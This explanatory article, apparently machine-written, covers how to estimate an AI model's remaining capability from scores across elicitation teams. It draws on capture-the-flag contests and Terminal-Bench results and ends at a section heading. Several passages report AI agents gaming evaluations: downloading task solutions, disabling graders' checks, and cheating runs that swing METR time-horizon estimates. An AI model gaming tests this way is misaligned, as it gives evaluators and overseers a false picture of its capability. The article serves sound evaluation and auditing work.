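# Estimating a model's remaining capability from the spread of scores across elicitation teams

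## What several teams' scores can and cannot say about a model's ceiling

Capability elicitation is the work of getting the best possible performance on a task from a fixed AI model. Teams do this by writing better prompts, giving the model tools, letting it try several times, or fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples. Two teams working on the same model rarely get the same score. An assessor judging how dangerous or useful the model is may therefore have several scores, and may want to use the differences between them to estimate how much higher the model could score. Part of that estimate is ordinary statistics, but the rest depends on facts about the teams and tasks that the scores do not include.

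Two hacking contests of March 2025 illustrate the difficulty. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, opened tracks for AI agents at two capture-the-flag events on the training platform Hack The Box. In a capture-the-flag event each challenge hides a string of text, the flag, and contestants recover it by breaking a cipher, taking a program apart or exploiting a weak server. The first event, AI vs Humans, had 20 challenges; the second, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, published the agents' results:

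| Agent | AI vs Humans (of 20) | Cyber Apocalypse (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | 19 | – |
| imperturbable | 19 | – |
| Cyagent | 18 | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | – |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 | 2 |
| Palisade Aider | – | 3 |

The teams' effort varied far more than the top scores did. CAI's builders spent about 500 developer hours on their agent, while the entrant behind imperturbable spent 17. Both scored 19 in the first contest.

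*Spread* means how much the teams' scores differ, measured as either the best score minus the worst or the standard deviation. The two contests have similar spreads on both measures (own calculation). The gap between best and worst is 25 percentage points in the first and 29 in the second, and the standard deviations are about 12 and 14 points. But five of the seven agents in the first contest finished within one challenge of each other, close to full marks, while the top agent in the second finished 15 challenges ahead of the next.

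### What lay behind the two sets of scores

The first test was *saturated*, meaning that the leading scores were at or near the maximum. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses the word for a test that no longer separates the high scorers. Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that its own React&Plan agent would solve about half of the challenges, judging by that agent's record on older ones. But React&Plan solved 14 of 20, and four other agents each solved 19.

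A far more capable agent could have solved at most one more challenge. So the tie between 17 hours and 500 hours could mean that the extra hours made no difference, or that the test was too easy to show the difference. The second contest, held a week later with harder challenges, gives some support to the latter. CAI and Palisade's Claude Code agent (an off-the-shelf coding tool with a prompt for hacking challenges) had tied on 19 in the first contest, but in the second, one solved 20 and the other 5. The comparison is imperfect because CAI's team upgraded its system between the contests.

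Cyber Apocalypse had a different defect. About two thirds of its challenges required the agent to interact with an external machine, and Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade had not designed its software for this. That put roughly 41 challenges out of reach and left about 21 (own calculation). Five out of 21 is still a poor result, so the missing connection does not explain everything, but the scores of 5, 3 and 2 largely measure Palisade's tooling. The top score is flawed too. According to *CAI* (2025), the team's paper on its framework, the team stopped its agent after three hours of an event that ran for days. Three of the four agents also came from one group, and agents with a common origin tend to fail together, so the *effective number of teams* (the number of independent teams that would give as much information as the correlated ones) was below four.

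The entrants also did not all use the same model. CAI's team picked Claude 3.7 Sonnet after comparing seven models on 23 challenges. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, entered Claude itself and reported a score of 19 of 20 and 30th place, a rank that Palisade's list gives to FCT. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) mentions OpenAI's o1 alongside Claude, and counts eight AI teams where Palisade lists seven agents. Because the scores mix differences between teams with differences between models, they cannot measure one model's remaining capability, though they are useful for learning to read a spread. A later experiment, reported in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), came closer to the design an assessor needs. It paired each of four agent frameworks with the same three Claude models on one fresh set of challenges, so the four results for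 any one model differ by framework.

### Why a single score is a lower bound

A language model only takes in text and puts out text. To attack a server, it needs a program that gives it prompts, runs the commands it writes, returns the output, keeps its notes, and repeats the cycle until the task is done or the budget runs out. This program is called a *scaffold*, though many sources, including Petrov and Volkov, call it a harness. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists scaffolds among the main elicitation techniques, along with prompts that encourage the model to break a task up, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise each other. It cites research in which the gains from such techniques were comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much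 computing power in training.

With effects of that size, a score measures a model and a method together. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further and argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a test configuration. Success on a task is also stronger evidence about the model than failure. If an agent solves a challenge fairly, the model can solve it, but a failure shows only that this method did not solve it on this budget.

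Critics and developers commonly describe an evaluation result as a lower bound. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), an outsider could exceed the developer's result with a better harness, more compute, or different intuitions about the model's strengths.

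In its elicitation guidelines, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. It recommends checking this afterwards by having another team try to improve the result. METR presented these recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

The bound holds only for valid scores. A score can exceed what the model can do if an agent finds the answer online or a team tunes its prompts on the same items it will report. The International Network warns of errors in both directions, since weak elicitation can underestimate capability and overfitted elicitation can distort the results.

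### Ceiling, endpoint and headroom

The *model ceiling* is the highest valid score that any permitted method could get from the fixed model on the stated tasks within the stated budget. Which methods are permitted depends on the threat. METR's guidelines include fine-tuning where outsiders might obtain the model's weights, and treat it as less important where they cannot. *Headroom* is the model ceiling minus the best valid score so far.

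The *endpoint* is the highest score possible for the kind of team in the sample, and it can lie below the model ceiling. Write B for the best valid score so far, E for the endpoint and C for the model ceiling. Any method open to teams of the sampled kind is also a permitted method, so B ≤ E ≤ C, and the headroom splits in two:

C − B = (E − B) + (C − E)

More teams of the same kind can close the gap E − B. Only a different kind of team can close C − E.

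Suppose a test has 100 tasks. The model can solve 60 of them when an agent gives it a command line, and 25 more when the agent can also operate a debugger (a tool for pausing a running program and inspecting its memory). No permitted method solves the other 15. Four teams, all with command-line agents, score 52, 55, 57 and 58. Adding more teams with command-line agents cannot raise the best score above 60. Here E − B is 60 − 58 = 2, C − E is 85 − 60 = 25, and the headroom is 27.

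If a debugger instead helped with none of the tasks, the headroom would fall to 2, but the four scores would stay the same. No calculation on those scores can distinguish the two cases, because no team did anything whose result depends on the debugger.

Something close to this happened with GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model itself saves, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapter still produced 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than the Standard harness at maximum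 effort.

If a dozen teams all kept the Standard harness and varied only the reasoning effort, their endpoint would be near 63%, and they could agree closely with one another. The model's ceiling is at least 99.9% if the assessor's rules permit the adapter. If the rules exclude it, for example to compare developers under identical conditions, the ceiling is different and may be close to the Standard figure.

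### Narrow spreads and wide ones

When several teams finish close together, one explanation is that they are all near the model's ceiling. The teams have different tools and spend very different amounts of time, so the obvious common cause is the model. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), who built CAI at the security company Alias Robotics, took the cluster of AI scores in the first contest to suggest that agents had reached "a performance ceiling on standard Jeopardy challenges". In the Jeopardy format, contestants work through a board of separate puzzles.

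The other explanation is that all the teams lack the same thing. Anthropic reports that every AI team in the contest failed the same challenge, which about 14% of the human teams solved. The *union score*, the share of tasks that at least one team solves, was therefore 19 out of 20, no better than the best single agent. Hack The Box does not know why the agents failed, but guesses that the challenge required inspecting a running program's memory, or that its code was scrambled in a way the agents could not undo. If the first guess is right, a better tool might have been enough to solve the challenge.

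This evidence is weak support for a performance ceiling. The test had only 20 challenges, so a team that scored 19 could have solved just one more, and the test's limit explains the cluster of scores at least as well as a limit in the models does. Contests in this format could still be too hard for AI teams to finish. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that at Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest in November 2025, one human team completed all 36 challenges and the best AI team completed 32. More recently, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues) suggests that capture-the-flag tests may be approaching saturation, which is a reason to expect more clusters like this one.

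A failure shared by several models can look like a capability limit when it comes from how they were tested. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved anything past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with a harness that retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. An assessor who had seen only the leaderboard would have found almost no spread among several models from competing developers, and would have had good reason to infer a limit that did not exist. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but one valid success is enough to disprove the limit.

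Wide spreads are ambiguous too. The low scores may come from weak teams, in which case the best score could be close to the ceiling no matter how far it is above the lowest. If Palisade had not entered Cyber Apocalypse, there would have been one score of 20 and no spread, but the models' capabilities would have been the same. Any rule that estimates more headroom from a larger spread will be wrong here.

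Alternatively, the top team may have found a method that few others know. In that case the spread is relevant to headroom, since other teams can adopt the method, combine it with their own and perhaps outscore its inventor. The 500 hours behind CAI make this a plausible explanation for part of its lead in the second contest, while Palisade's tooling shows that the first explanation certainly accounts for another part. The published scores do not show how much of the lead each explains.

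Reading the failed runs can help explain the spread. METR separates "spurious" failures, which a bug fix or modest work on the scaffold would resolve, from "real" ones that have no obvious fix. Palisade's trouble with external machines looks spurious. If most of the low-scoring teams' failures are spurious, the spread mostly reflects weak teams. If their agents ran properly, made sensible attempts and still failed where the leader succeeded, the better explanation is that the leader found a rare method. The leading agent's failures are worth reading too, because a spurious one is direct evidence that the model could score higher.

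### Three questions for the assessor

*How much would more teams of this kind add?* This is the easiest question to answer, provided that the new teams are *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that before anyone sees the scores, every ordering of the results is equally likely. The entrants to Cyber Apocalypse were not exchangeable. Palisade had built its agents for local files, but most of the challenges ran on external machines, so anyone who knew both facts could have said in advance who was likely to come last.

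To estimate the endpoint, the assessor has to extrapolate beyond the highest observed score, using an assumption about how scores become rarer towards the top. This doesn't work on a saturated test, because scores are limited by the maximum mark instead of the model's ceiling. From the first contest, an assessor could conclude that agents of that kind would reach 19 or 20 out of 20, but would learn almost nothing about how they would do on harder challenges.

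The sampled teams' scores can't show how much further a different kind of team could get, which is the gap C − E. Evidence about that gap has to come from failed runs, the record of outsiders who tried to beat published results, or a deliberate attempt with another scaffold. Such an attempt need not be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's run with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run with the Standard harness.

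## Making the scores comparable and removing invalid results

The two hacking contests mixed several models, so they cannot supply the numbers for a calculation about one. Terminal-Bench can. It tests work in a command-line terminal: each task gives an agent an instruction in English, a sandboxed computer and hidden tests that check the result. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. From its public leaderboard, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected nine entries that all ran Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of February 2026, under nine organisations' scaffolds:

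| Scaffold | Organisation | Score (%) | Published ± |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeCode | ForgeCode | 79.8 | 1.6 |
| Capy | Capy | 75.3 | 2.4 |
| Terminus-KIRA | KRAFTON AI | 74.7 | 2.6 |
| TongAgents | Bigai | 71.9 | 2.7 |
| Droid | Factory | 69.9 | 2.5 |
| Crux | Roam | 66.9 | none |
| Mux | Coder | 66.5 | 2.5 |
| Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench | 62.9 | 2.7 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 58.0 | 2.9 |

The mean is 69.5 and the standard deviation is 6.75 points (own calculation). *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives this model's range on the leaderboard as 58.0 to 76.4. No row above has 76.4, so at least one scaffold outside the nine did better than Capy.

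Before using such a list, an assessor should check that the teams ran the same model in the same setting, on the same tasks, with the same time, money and number of attempts, and then remove any wins that do not count. The nine scores pass only some of these checks.

### Model, tasks, budget and attempts

All nine rows list Opus 4.6, but none gives the reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts. Gorinova and colleagues point out that changing this setting can change the result even when the model's name and the agent's code stay the same. They want leaderboards to require the model, the scaffold version, the dataset version and an identifier for the environment with every submission. Records are also incomplete on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software bugs. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a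 single usable model label on only 61 of its 134 submissions. Some entries had a web address instead of a label, and two different labels referred to the same model.

The nine teams also used the same task list, but some tasks differed between teams because they depend on software packages, websites or online services that changed after the maintainers released the test. A task that worked in February could therefore be broken by April. Terminal-Bench adopted a numbering rule with version 4.0 so that users can tell when old scores are no longer comparable. Under this rule, teams must run every trial again whenever the maintainers add tasks, correct prompts or change computing resources.

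Time limits are harder to judge. According to Guo and colleagues, the leaderboard's rules forbid teams from changing the time limits or computing resources, so the nine nominally had equal budgets. But an equal limit favours fast scaffolds. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the failed trials on version 2.1, the repaired version of the test, had run out of time. The share was 68% under Claude Code and 18% under Google's Gemini CLI. They then raised the limits to as much as 32 times the original. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, this closed the Codex scaffold's lead over Terminus 2, which had been about 20 percentage points at the standard limit. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, a gap of 30 points shrank to 5.

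Some of the spread among the nine Opus 4.6 scores may also reflect differences in speed, although Buchanan and colleagues did not run that test on Opus 4.6. Whether speed matters depends on which ceiling the assessor wants to estimate. An attacker with a week to spare is not bound by a limit of minutes, so the assessor needs runs with longer limits to estimate what that attacker could achieve. If the assessor wants to know what the model can do within the time limit, the slow scaffolds' low scores are valid.

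The leaderboard does not limit spending, but a full run need not cost much. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a paper on another scaffold that used Opus 4.6, reports a mean cost of $0.90 per trial. At that rate, five attempts at all 89 tasks would cost about $400 (own calculation).

Scores are comparable only if they are based on the same number of attempts per task. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) reports that its agent solved 62.2% of 445 trials, but solved 78.7% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. The first figure would put the agent just below Terminus 2 in the table, and the second would put it above Capy. Terminal-Bench averages over five attempts, as the first figure does, so the nine scores are comparable in this respect. A scaffold may still make several tries within one attempt and keep the best, as long as it finishes in time and has no access to the hidden tests. An assessor should not correct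 for this, because it is part of elicitation.

### Defective tasks

A benchmark can include tasks that are impossible to pass because the instructions omit something the hidden tests require, or the machine has too little memory for any correct solution. The highest valid score is then below 100%, so subtracting the best observed score from 100% overestimates how much the score could still improve.

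Before its release, Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated review and attempts to exploit it. Within months, users had filed more than 50 defect reports. Buchanan and colleagues led the repair and found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks. Some tasks had more than one problem: in 16 the tests did not match the instructions, in 12 something outside the task had changed since release, and in 8 the environment or its resources were inadequate. The maintainers published the corrected set as version 2.1 in May 2026.

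The pass rates before and after, averaged over all the agents that Buchanan and colleagues ran, show how much a defect can hide:

| Task | Version 2.0 (%) | Version 2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0 | 80.0 |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0 | 69.2 |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0 | 66.7 |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0 | 66.7 |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0 | 53.3 |
| install-windows-3.11 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| filter-js-from-html | 0.0 | 6.7 |
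| overfull-hbox | 53.3 | 36.7 |

On the first five tasks, agents had often produced valid solutions that the old tests rejected. No agent passed sam-cell-seg, install-windows-3.11 or filter-js-from-html on version 2.0. If no valid solution could pass them, the highest possible score was 86 of 89, or 96.6%, and the gap above ForgeCode's 79.8% falls from 20.2 points to 16.8 (own calculation). If valid solutions also could not pass the three tasks with 5% pass rates, the maximum was 93.3%. The overfull-hbox test, by contrast, accepted wrong answers because a broken build left it without the right answer to compare against. Of the 28 pass rates, 17 rose after the repairs, 10 fell and one stayed the same.

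Defects in a test affect some teams more than others. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists scores on both versions of the test for two of the nine entries. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, the largest gain that Terminal-Bench (2026) reports for any pairing in its comparison. Terminus 2 rose only from 62.9% to 63.8%, so it went from 4.9 points ahead to 6.3 points behind. Claude Code's original score, which was the lowest of the nine and contributed the most to the standard deviation, was therefore low largely because of the test. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier case in which the task environments lacked a small software package, which crashed Claude Code. When the Chinese developer Z.ai fixed this and other problems in the environments, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 52.4% to 57.9% with no change to the model.

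The best remedy is to run all nine scaffolds again on version 2.1. An option that takes less compute is to compare them only on the 61 tasks that the repair left unchanged, which requires results for each task, not just totals. These results seem to be available for most entries. In *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, Johnson and Helm (2026) found public records covering at least 90% of the runs for 65 of the 75 systems on the 2.0 leaderboard.

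If nobody has repaired a test, the assessor has to find its defects. The most reliable check is to run each task's reference solution, since a task whose own solution fails is certainly broken. This check misses tasks whose tests accept the reference solution but reject other correct ones. To find those, Buchanan and colleagues had AI agents review each task's instructions, tests and past runs. The agents flagged 71% of the 28 tasks that the maintainers changed, and 57% of all the tasks they flagged were among those 28. Those rates are good enough for choosing which tasks a person should review first, but not for discarding tasks automatically.

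An assessor also should not discard tasks just because nobody has solved them. Liu and colleagues examined the 51 tasks on SWE-bench Verified that none of the ten leading agents solved. Before any of these agents existed, annotators had estimated how long a person would need for each task. They put 33% of the unsolved tasks at over an hour and only 14% at under 15 minutes, compared with 49% at under 15 minutes for the 285 tasks that all ten agents solved. If the tasks were unsolved only because they were broken, their estimates would not skew longer in this way, so many of them are probably just hard.

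### Wins that do not count

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sorts invalid successes into two types. In *solution contamination*, the model finds information that reveals the answer, such as an online walkthrough. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, for example by disabling the checks it is supposed to satisfy. CAISI found successful cheating of these kinds in at least 0.3% of its logs for Cybench, a hacking test. For SWE-bench Verified, the figures were at least 0.1% for contamination and at least 0.2% for gaming. Cheating at these rates would hardly change a score.

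It can be far more common when a scaffold encourages it, as with the top entry in the table. ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing an instruction file for itself. Terminal-Bench's maintainers report in an update on leaderboard integrity that the agent multiple times downloaded the task's solution from the internet and put it in that file. They rescored those trials to zero. Under their rules, a model that exploits a loophole (reward hacking) loses the trial, while a submitter who tampers with the test or gives the agent task-specific information (cheating) loses the whole entry. The maintainers list ForgeCode among the cases of cheating but applied the milder penalty, so its entry remains.

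The update gives no new total for ForgeCode. Johnson and Helm list ForgeCode with Opus 4.6 at 81.8%, two points above the 79.8% in Gorinova and colleagues' table. One trial in 445 is worth 0.22 points, so the difference amounts to nine trials (own calculation). This is consistent with the higher figure coming from before the rescoring and the lower from after it, but neither paper explains the difference. If 79.8% still includes invalid wins, rescoring another 20 trials would bring ForgeCode level with Capy.

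Given the current record, an assessor should do every calculation both with and without ForgeCode. With it, the best score is 79.8, the mean 69.5 and the standard deviation 6.75. Without it, they are 75.3, 68.3 and 5.93 (own calculation). Excluding ForgeCode probably discards evidence of some real capability, because most of its wins may well be legitimate, but including it risks treating downloaded answers as the best result anyone has drawn from the model.

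ForgeCode's small published margin of 1.6 points reflects how well the result repeats. An agent that downloads the answer will get the same result every time, so a small margin doesn't show that the result is valid.

The maintainers now require a full record of every passing trial, and an AI judge reads each one for signs of reward hacking. DebugML's paper on Meerkat, an auditing tool, argues that judges that read records one at a time miss failures that are visible only across many records. For example, an instruction file containing the answer may look harmless in one run but suspicious when it appears in twenty. Meerkat groups similar records and sends an agent to investigate the groups that seem likely to contain failures. The paper reports that it uncovered widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark.

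On some measures, the result depends largely on how cheating is handled. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treats the runs in which the model cheated. That choice matters far more than any refinement of the statistics, so an assessor should state it beside the number.

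### What the published margin means

To separate real differences from luck, the assessor needs to know what the "±" in the table means. It could be a standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the true one) or a 95% confidence interval, which is about twice as wide. Snorkel AI describes the margins on Terminal-Bench as 95% confidence intervals, but Guo and colleagues call them standard errors.

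Suppose an agent has a fixed chance p of passing a given task. The pass rate over five attempts then has a variance of p(1 − p)/5, which is largest when p is one half. Even if p were one half for every one of the 89 tasks, the standard error of the total score would be only 2.4 points, and an estimate of that error from the results could not exceed 2.6 (own calculation). Three of the eight published margins exceed 2.6 points, so they are too large to be standard errors of this kind.

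The results of *KISS Sorcar* support the same conclusion. Its agent passed 39 tasks every time and failed 19 every time, so only the other 31 contributed random variation to the score. Depending on how the passes were distributed among those 31, the standard error is between 1.25 and 1.53 points, which gives a 95% interval of ± 2.4 to 3.0. Most of the published margins fall in the range for the 95% interval. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports margins for a different model that it explicitly labels as standard errors. These are 1.6 points on version 2.0 and 1.4 on version 2.1, also close to half of the leaderboard's figures.

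So the margins are 95% intervals, and they cover only the random variation from rerunning the same 89 tasks. A score is less certain as a measure of terminal work in general, because the agent might have done better or worse on another 89 tasks. From *KISS Sorcar*'s results, the standard error that includes this task-to-task variation is a little over 4 points (own calculation). The smaller uncertainty, from reruns alone, is the right one for estimating the model's ceiling on a stated set of tasks.

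### How much of the spread is noise

Write X for a team's published score, T for the score it would average over endless reruns, and e for the luck in the published run, so that X = T + e. If the luck has nothing to do with how good the team is, the variances add up, and the variance of the real differences is what remains after a subtraction:

Var(T) = Var(X) − Var(e)

The nine scores have a variance of 6.75², or 45.5. Dividing each published margin by 1.96 gives a standard error, and the squares of these average 1.65. Subtracting this average leaves a real variance of about 43.9, which is a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Luck in the runs accounts for less than 4% of the variance. If the margins were themselves standard errors, the real standard deviation would still be 6.3 points. On this evidence, nearly all of the spread would recur if the teams ran the same scaffolds again on the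 same tasks, including any part of it caused by defective tasks and downloaded solutions.

Capy's lead of 0.6 points over Terminus-KIRA, its neighbour in the table, is only a third of its standard error, so the assessor should treat the two as tied. But ForgeCode's lead of 4.5 points over Capy is about three times its standard error.

The published margins of error may be too small, because each comes from a single submission and leaves out variation between submissions. A repeat submission runs on other machines, at another date and often with changed software. For example, Snorkel AI lists Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini CLI on version 2.1 at 65.8% in one table and 67.1% in another, while Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard lists it at 70.7%. The pages do not explain these differences, which are large relative to margins of about 3 points.

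On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found five cases in which the same scaffold and model appeared more than once, with scores that differed by 2.6, 3.0, 5.4, 8.2 and 23.2 points (median 5.4). Where different scaffolds ran the same model, the median difference between the highest and lowest scores was 15.6 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which nine scaffolds used, the difference was 29.8 points.

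Comparing 5.4 with 15.6 somewhat overstates the effect of scaffolds, because a range grows with the number of scores in it. On average, nine draws from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations, while two draws span only 1.1. Dividing each range by its expected span gives a standard deviation of about 10 points for the nine scaffolds on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 7 for the eight on Claude Sonnet 4, and about 6 for the six on GPT-4o. The figure for repeat submissions is 4.8 if each case is treated as a pair (own calculation). The 6.75 points on Terminal-Bench are therefore ordinary for different scaffolds on one model, and the noise between submissions could be much larger than the published margins imply.

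The 4.8-point figure is useful as a worst-case limit on noise, but it is too high as an estimate. In the case with the largest difference, three submissions of one scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the scaffold itself changed between dates. Such improvements are part of elicitation, so subtracting them as noise would remove some of what the assessor wants to measure.

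The same audit is strong evidence against correcting weak teams' scores with scaffold differences measured on another model. It included nine comparisons in which two scaffolds had both run the same two models. In six of them, the gap between the scaffolds changed by a statistically significant amount from one model to the other, and in some the order of the scaffolds reversed.

### Why the best score is too high

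The highest score interests the assessor most, but it is also the one most likely to have been raised by luck. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem on Chatbot Arena, which rates models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. Some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best; Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues show that the expected maximum of several noisy ratings is always higher than the expected value of any one, even if the versions are equally good. To test this on the live site, they entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

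If entries are equally good and their luck is normally distributed, the error is a constant times the standard error. The constant is 0.56 for the best of two entries, 1.49 for nine and 2.25 for fifty. A common approximation, the square root of 2 ln n, considerably overstates the error for numbers this small, giving 2.10 for nine entries and 2.80 for fifty.

Entries that truly differ need a smaller correction, because the best one probably leads on merit. On average, the share of an entry's distance from the mean that comes from luck is Var(e)/Var(X). The best of n entries lies, on average, c standard deviations of X above the mean, where c is the constant just given. Multiplying the two gives the expected luck in the best score:

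excess = c × Var(e) / SD(X)

For the nine scores this is 1.49 × 1.65 / 6.75, or about 0.4 points. The following table repeats the calculation for the three views of the noise, with and without ForgeCode (own calculation):

| Assumed noise | Real SD, nine scores | Excess in the best | Real SD, without ForgeCode | Excess in the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins are 95% intervals | 6.6 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
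| Margins are standard errors | 6.3 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| As large as between repeat submissions on SWE-bench | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The first row has the best support. With that row's correction, ForgeCode's true average would be about 79.4 if its wins were valid, and Capy's would be about 74.9 if ForgeCode is left out. These corrections are small, and they matter less than having so few teams. With only nine scores, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 4.6 to 12.9 points, assuming a normal distribution.

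All of this assumes that each team submitted its only run. A team could instead run its scaffold ten times, for about $4,000 at *KISS Sorcar*'s prices, and submit the best result. With a standard error of 1.3 points, that would add about 2 points on average, and the published margin would not reflect it. Choosing the best of ten *different* scaffolds is legitimate elicitation to the extent that the scaffolds really differ, but the winner's score still includes some luck.

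A fresh run of the winning scaffold removes the problem, because nobody chose the second result for being high. Terminal-Bench describes a check of this kind for version 2.1 entries, in which a member of its team runs the evaluation. An assessor who can afford only one more experiment on the nine scaffolds could rerun the winning scaffold for about $400, using the repaired tasks and blocking access to the published solutions. That run would test for the combined effect of luck, task defects and downloaded answers on the original score.

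## How far the best of several teams is likely to fall short

Whether a tenth scaffold, from an organisation that has not entered yet, could beat ForgeCode's 79.8% depends on E − B, the gap between the endpoint for teams of this kind (E) and the best score so far (B). A rerun of ForgeCode would only show whether its own score holds up. Order statistics, the study of ranked values such as the largest and smallest in a sample, gives ways to estimate the gap. The standard textbook is *Order Statistics* (2003) by David and Nagaraja.

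The calculations below treat the teams' scores as independent draws from one distribution, as if the nine teams were drawn at random from a large pool of organisations that could have built a scaffold for Opus 4.6. Real teams share tools, so their nine scores provide less information than nine independent draws would.

### The chance of a new best

If ten teams are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the top score, so the tenth has a 10% chance of beating the other nine. In general, the next team after n sets a new best with probability 1/(n + 1). *A record-driven growth process* (2008) derives this one value at a time. The second value has a 1/2 chance of beating the first. The third is equally likely to rank lowest, middle or highest of the three, so it has a 1/3 chance of setting a new best. The shape of the score distribution doesn't affect these probabilities, because they depend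 only on how the scores rank.

If m new teams join n earlier ones and all the teams are exchangeable, the probability that a new team has the best score is m/(n + m). After nine teams, nine more have a 50% chance of producing a new best. A 90% chance takes 81 more teams, and a 95% chance takes 171 (own calculation).

The 50% figure caused some alarm in nuclear engineering, where analysts simulate an accident 59 times with varied inputs and take the highest result as a safety bound. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, Pál and Makai (2005) generated one batch of 58 results with a maximum of about 45, then 1,000 more batches from the same distribution. The maximum was higher in 224 of them, and the highest was 132. They also proved that the probability of at least k of n repeat batches having a higher maximum than the first is 1 − k/(n + 1), which is one half for a single repeat.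 Only 224 of their repeats exceeded the first batch because its maximum happened to be high.

The rule assumes no ties. When teams can tie for the top score, a new team is less likely to beat it than the rule predicts. In the first hacking contest, with seven agents, the rule gives an eighth agent a 12.5% chance of a new best. But four agents had already scored 19 out of 20, so the eighth would have needed full marks.

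Statisticians call each new best a record. The expected number of records among nine teams, counting the first, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9, or 2.8. *Records in the classical and quantum standard map* (2015) notes that for n teams this sum grows roughly as the natural logarithm of n plus 0.577. Going from nine teams to 18 therefore adds only about 0.7 expected records (own calculation). Records are independent of each other, so a recent one does not change the odds of another. Suppose two leaderboards each have 20 exchangeable entries, and the latest entry set the top score on one while the third entry set it on the other. The next entry has the same 1 in 21 chance of taking the lead on each. A long time without a new best therefore adds no evidence, beyond the number of entries, that the teams have reached their limit.

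### Where the best team stands among all possible teams

An assessor may also want to know how the best of nine compares with the whole pool of teams that could have entered. Let q be a percentile written as a fraction, such as 0.9. One random team falls below that percentile with probability q, and n independent teams all fall below it with probability qⁿ. The best of them therefore exceeds it with probability

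1 − qⁿ

The chance that none of nine teams is in the top tenth of the pool is 0.9⁹, or 39%. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017) gives 29 as the sample size needed for 95% confidence that the highest value is above the 90th percentile, and 59 for the 95th percentile. With nine teams, an assessor can be 95% confident only that the best is above the 72nd percentile (own calculation).

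*Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) gives the more general result that the share of the pool between any two ranked scores follows a beta distribution, however the scores themselves are distributed. With nine teams, on average 80% of the pool lies between the worst and best scores, 10% lies below the worst, and 10% lies above the best. The 10% above the best is also the chance that a tenth team would set a new best.

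To estimate the shortfall in points, the assessor has to assume a shape for the distribution of teams' scores, because the share of possible teams that would beat the best one does not determine the margin. If a tenth of possible teams would beat ForgeCode, they might do so by one point or by 15. *Extreme value and record statistics in heavy-tailed processes with long-range memory* (2011) makes the same distinction for records, whose expected number does not depend on the distribution but whose size generally does.

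### Estimating the endpoint from the best and worst scores

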